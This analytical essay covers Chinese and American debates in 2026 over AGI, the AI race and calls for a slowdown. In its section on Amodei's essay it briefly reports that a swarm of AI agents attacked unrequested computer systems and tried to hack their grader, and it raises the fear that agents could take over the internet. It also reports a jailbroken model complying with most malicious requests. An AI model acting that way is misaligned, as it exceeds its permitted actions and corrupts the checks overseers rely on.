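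Some Chinese experts doubt that AI will pay off soon. Fu (2025) quotes many of them in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, saw AI as a new case of the Solow paradox, in which companies invest heavily in a technology but productivity across the economy doesn't rise to match. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, thought large models were overhyped and still some way from being real tools of production.

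Daniel Fu calls this scepticism the prevailing consensus, but the survey he cites dates from March 2023, before China's first AI chatbot came out. Not all the sceptics doubt AGI. Zhu Songchun, who called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance", heads a state-backed institute in Beijing that is trying to build AGI. He complains that enthusiasm for large models has pushed basic research aside.

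### The engineers at AGI-Next

Several Chinese developers at AGI-Next, a summit at Tsinghua University on 10 January 2026, thought that chatbots were nearing their limits and that the industry should turn to agents, according to Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026).

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned against reading too much into China's success with open models. In ChinaTalk's translated transcript, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said the gap with the United States "might still be widening", because most American models are closed. His warning is somewhat more credible because Zhipu had just gone public, which would normally give its founder a reason to sound confident. Tang also described AGI as "very long-term" work that would not bring quick results.

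Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years, according to Particle.news' *Chinese AI Leaders See Less Than 20% Chance of Overtaking U.S.* He thought the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power. He said American companies put much of it into next-generation research, while his side used most of its supply to meet delivery commitments. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia falls within Lin's range, although it covers chip production rather than the computing power developers already have.

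Lin saw some advantage in having few chips, because developers then have to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware. He wondered whether China could design its next models and chips together.

Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, listed other obstacles. China had plenty of electricity, he said, but it needed better lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and better software for the chips. He was more concerned that too few Chinese researchers would take big risks on unproven ideas. Once someone had shown that a method worked, he said, Chinese teams were confident they could reproduce it, perhaps within a few months.

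Yao's description fits Huang Ping's "from 1 to 10". It is also relevant to the American theory, because if Chinese teams can reproduce each advance within months, they can stay close behind unless American progress speeds up sharply. Lin's odds are for overtaking the leaders, which is much harder than keeping up with them. China could fail to take the lead by 2031 and still be close enough for the contest to continue.

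### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

The American case for haste also assumes that China's government is trying to reach AGI as fast as it can. In the Five-Year Plan, the government encourages work on agents, robots and other kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI in the American sense or general-purpose AI, which handles many kinds of task without necessarily matching people at them.

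Top leaders first used the term in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, when the Politburo called for developing the technology. A staged debate that ChinaTalk published in early 2025 cites two later uses of the term. A couple of months after the Politburo meeting, an article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, contrasted it with specialised AI and described the technology as in its early stages. The industry ministry then included it in a funding round, but the projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Both uses suggest that officials had versatile systems like ChatGPT in mind.

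Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that this reading no longer works because the 2026 plan lists general-purpose large models separately, so the other term should mean something more. This is a good argument about the wording, but it doesn't show how much priority the government gives AGI. The AI entry in the plan's list of frontier projects covers chips, software, algorithms, data and security. The closest thing to AGI, a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", appears under brain science, after research on treating brain diseases.

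The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the fullest case that AGI is a top priority for the Chinese government. It traces this priority to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which called for research on general AI models and theory. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed Zhu Songchun's institute, and Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai later set up AGI programmes. On this account, the government expects wider use of AI and the pursuit of AGI to help each other, so its emphasis on applications doesn't show indifference to AGI.

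That last point is sound, but the evidence that AGI is "central" is weaker. The case relies partly on treating the AI Plus targets as AGI goals, but China could meet those targets for agents and smart devices with AI well short of AGI. It also relies on the ambitions of companies such as Alibaba, whose chief executive has called AGI a certainty.

Johanna Costigan, an independent writer who took part in DigiChina's forum, thinks AGI is one long-term aim among several. The government mentioned it in the five-year plan but left it out of the work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Kyle Chan acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but finds that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, on winning users, and on building AI into phones, cars and robots. He thinks this is partly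 because they can't get enough chips, so their present choices don't show what they would do with more.

Funding plans also support Costigan's argument. In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China promised AI companies 1 trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year. ChinaTalk calculated that this was far below the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, an American data-centre project. The bank's money was also meant for robots, new materials and biomanufacturing. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptics had the better case, but warned that this could change.

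China's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip are the best evidence of how long its government expects the contest to last. Brookings reports that China imposed them to favour its own chip industry after the United States loosened its export controls on the H200. A government that expected AGI to settle the contest by 2030 would probably have let its developers buy as many of the chips as they could. The limits make more sense if the government expects the contest to last long enough for Chinese chips to improve. This evidence is not conclusive, because officials may also have feared that the United States would cut off supply again, and developers could still rent computing power abroad.

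Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning it is interested in AGI but has not staked its plans on it. Many leading Chinese scientists think AGI will require experience of the physical world, gained through robots, which would take much longer than having software improve itself. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, holds a similar view. Qian suspects that China's shortage of computing power makes such theories more attractive there, because they give Chinese factories and robots a larger role.

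Chinese laboratories are nevertheless doing some of what Americans call recursive self-improvement, though they usually don't use the term. In September 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to automate coding and research, whatever they believe about AGI. China could therefore end up in the race that Americans describe even if its government never decides to enter it.

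## Chinese replies in 2026 to American calls for a lead and a slowdown

In May 2026, Anthropic argued that the next two years could determine which country leads in AI. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development that would preserve the American lead. Chinese officials, state newspapers and scholars responded to both, and their responses varied more than the early headlines suggested.

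### The case for a lead by 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents two scenarios for that year. The company expects AI to be powerful enough by then to transform economies and armies. In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by putting AI to use faster. Anthropic estimated the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more and thought the United States had "only a limited period of time" to secure a longer one.

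Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too little computing power. On its account, they stay close to the Americans by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. If the American government closed these routes, Chinese developers would feel the full effect of the shortage and the gap would widen, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI increasingly helps to build the next model.

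Anthropic fears the Communist Party would use a lead to automate repression and shift the military balance. It also thinks a close contest would push companies in both countries to release models without proper safety work. It cites tests by an American government centre in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but expects them to go best when the United States is well ahead.

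Anthropic doesn't like the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Chinese critics of the race framing make the same point. But in Anthropic's first scenario the American lead is self-reinforcing, so whoever is ahead in 2028 would be very hard to catch.

In an unsigned article published on 10 June 2026, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused Anthropic of promoting itself by belittling Chinese companies, using the American government to weaken its competitors, and seeking more sales abroad. The newspaper noted that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at salaries of up to $295,000. It also cited an analysis according to which Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's, and it advised the company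 to cut prices.

Anthropic does have a commercial motive, since it would gain from restrictions on cheaper rivals. But the reporters expressly set aside the merits of the proposals. They didn't address the safety tests or the fear of automated repression, and they didn't dispute that the next two years might be decisive. The American political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputed this last claim in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, arguing that past general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies.

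### Xi's alternative in July

Xi Jinping called for "human wisdom and international consensus" to guide AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Chen and Gu (2026) reported in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* for the state-run Global Times. He opposed dominance by one country and the "overstretching" of national security, a standard Chinese complaint about American export controls. China was also promoting the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed at the conference a year earlier.

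China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jia Guide, made a similar appeal that month. He said China was helping other countries share in AI's benefits and wanted to narrow the divides between them. This message is likely to attract governments that have neither advanced chips nor leading AI companies. It would also serve China's interests, because a country that proposes an international body usually has a large say in how it works.

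State media link influence over the rules for AI to technical strength. Chen and Gu begin their account of China's work on governance with Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download. The passage appears under a heading about laying a foundation for governance "through strength at home". Anthropic also expects the leader in AI to have more say over the rules, but it does not want China to lead.

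### Amodei's slowdown

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was mainly about safety. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

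Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to doing at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check the other's compliance. Companies could keep training models but would take more time to make them safe. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

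The second step involves China. If Chinese companies don't slow down too, American companies can do so only until their lead runs out. Amodei therefore wanted to protect the lead with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against smuggling, distillation and remote access to foreign data centres. According to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), he also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world".

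### Officials, state media and the experts they quote

Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI well. He called for open and inclusive development that benefits everyone, but did not say whether AI companies should slow down.

State newspapers were harsher. The Global Times, which has a nationalist line, called the essay a "Cold War script" that hid measures to contain China behind a concern for safety. Some foreign coverage attributed the phrase to the government, as in the title of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. But the newspaper's wording can go well beyond what a ministry would say officially.

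In later editorials, the Global Times and China Daily attacked the order of Amodei's steps, saying he wanted to hold Chinese companies back first and then use the resulting lead to write global rules without China. They also accused American companies of exaggerating the Chinese threat to justify export controls, enormous spending and regulations that would keep out smaller American rivals. China Daily criticised Americans for seeing AI as an "existential, winner-take-all contest".

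This criticism has some merit. Amodei included China only in the third step, after democratic countries had agreed among themselves. By the time Chinese negotiators joined, the standards would be largely written and China's access to chips further reduced. But Amodei's worry about what happens if only one side slows down is reasonable, and critics don't answer it by questioning his motives.

Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were still adding computing power, developing new models and preparing to sell shares. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst the newspaper often quotes, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." By the end of November, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said their companies had slowed some internal work. If so, Ma's prediction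 was wrong, although Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next training run is much shorter than the year or two Amodei had wanted.

Several Chinese experts argued that the American supporters and opponents of a slowdown wanted the same thing. Qi (2026) collected their views for the Global Times in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium because he thought America would lose its edge over China. Amodei supported a slowdown only to the extent that America kept its edge. Ma concluded that officials wanted to preserve American dominance and companies wanted to stop their competitors from catching up. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument "a face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

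Both American camps wanted to stay ahead of China, but that doesn't mean containment was their real aim. Someone who sincerely feared losing control of AI and also distrusted the Communist Party could easily have written Amodei's essay. The two camps also disagreed about whether advanced AI was dangerous enough to justify going somewhat slower. And the American government had loosened its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, which a government bent on containment would have had little reason to do.

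Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, made a better argument in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. He warned that if rivalry crowded out cooperation, the major powers would lack common rules and basic safeguards as the technology advanced. He also opposed using AI governance to lock in existing advantages. His first point would hold even if Amodei's motives were good, because a country that leads in AI can still lose control of it. Xin works at a university rather than a ministry, but a state newspaper chose to quote him, so his comments are weak evidence of what Chinese scholars in general think.

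### Scepticism beyond the state media

Two months later, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment looked for opinion beyond these official outlets. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, they found that much of China's technology and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject the idea outright. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. They found similar reactions in the United States.

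Their evidence is of three kinds:

- Chinese technology and business media had mostly reported the debate factually, describing the positions of the different American executives and camps.
- Official criticism dealt overwhelmingly with how Amodei and others talk about China, and only lightly with the idea of slowing down.
- In conversations with the researchers, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about the risks of advanced AI and an interest in slowing development as one response.

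The conversations are the most interesting evidence and the hardest to check. People who talk to American researchers may be unusually open to cooperation and may have little influence on what China's top leaders decide.

The timing of the official reaction supports the second point. Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said in June and July that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered their statements, but no major policy debate followed, and the government didn't react until Amodei combined a slowdown with export controls and a warning about the Communist Party. This suggests that those additions caused most of the offence, although his essay also appeared less than two weeks before Xi was due in Washington, when any statement about China would have attracted more attention.

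On 16 November, an article in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, warned of a possible "intelligence explosion" in which AI came to pursue unexpected aims and put humanity's survival at risk. Thibodeau (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, one of the Carnegie researchers, considered it the strongest warning of its kind in such an authoritative publication. The article didn't call for a slowdown and may not signal a change of policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese officials regard all talk of catastrophic risk as an American trick.

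### The summit and the AI dialogue

Altman had told Fortune that Xi and President Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Neither leader wanted a slowdown. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) quotes Trump as writing before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

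Trump had also called efforts to restrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, whereas the Global Times' experts thought a slowdown would benefit only America. Both could be right about different policies. China would catch up if American companies slowed down alone, but it might not if the United States also cut off more of China's chip supply, as Amodei wanted.

Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials from the two countries discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit. During the visit, from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and said the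 next meeting would take place by November. Xi said that AI must stay under human control, and Trump said afterwards that he still meant to outpace China.

Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, told Newsweek that the two sides had held "the first AI Dialogue" during the visit and would use the November round to work on preventing misuse (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). He urged Americans not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI. He also wanted the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes", whereas Amodei had proposed brakes that Americans would control. Xie's language was much warmer than the foreign ministry's two weeks earlier, though it did not amount to support for a slowdown.

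Xi and Trump met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a further agreement to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's brief account of the meeting adds little to these statements, as Thibodeau noted. It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of the dialogue planned for November.

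### Rejecting a race while seeking an advantage

Chinese officials tell foreigners that AI should not be a contest with winners and losers, but in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to seek superiority in AI, or an advantage, depending on the translation. The 15th Five-Year Plan likewise aims for the initiative in "fierce international competition". This contrast weakens the Chinese position, since an American could fairly conclude that China objects to the race mainly because it is behind.

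Xie came closest to answering this charge, though only indirectly. He said relations between the two countries should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match that one side has to lose. On this view, a country may try as hard as it likes to get ahead, as long as it doesn't hold the other back. Most of what Xi has asked for at home, such as better chips, software and basic research, fits this view. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said in the Global Times that Americans expect a rival to push them down because that is what they would do in its place.

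The distinction between outpacing a rival and obstructing it is real, and it makes the Chinese position more consistent than it first looks. But China also obstructs rivals when it controls important supplies, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many advanced products need. The distinction also fails in military matters, where one country's gain can leave the other less safe even if neither obstructs the other. Anthropic cites Chinese military strategists who see AI as a way to catch up with the American armed forces and then surpass them, an ambition that does not fit Xie's idea of a friendly race.

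### "Development is paramount"

On 30 November, Amodei and Altman published new essays on the pace of AI. Amodei wanted laws that would impose a 60-to-90-day waiting period on major new capabilities and let a government body block unsafe advances. Two days later, Chinese experts responded at a forum in Hong Kong, whose hosts included Tsinghua University. The forum's theme was a trustworthy, safe and inclusive future for AI (谢 2026, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*).

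Gao Wen said that "development is paramount," according to a South China Morning Post report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). Gao lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. He now directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He is closer to the government than most scholars, but he was not speaking for it.

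Gao's full position was less absolute than the quotation. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. These are among the systems that worry Amodei most, but he would slow the whole field until companies had better ways to make them safe, rather than restrict them individually as Gao would.

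Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred that the pace depend on evidence and the market rather than on a few chief executives. He wanted to regulate AI like civil aviation, where companies must meet strict safety rules but remain free to innovate. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the discussion, was more cautious. He warned that the companies behind the leading models might not know in advance when a model would break through the limits they had set. If he is right, regulators would struggle to apply Gao's rule, because they could not tell which systems to restrict until one had already broken through its limits.
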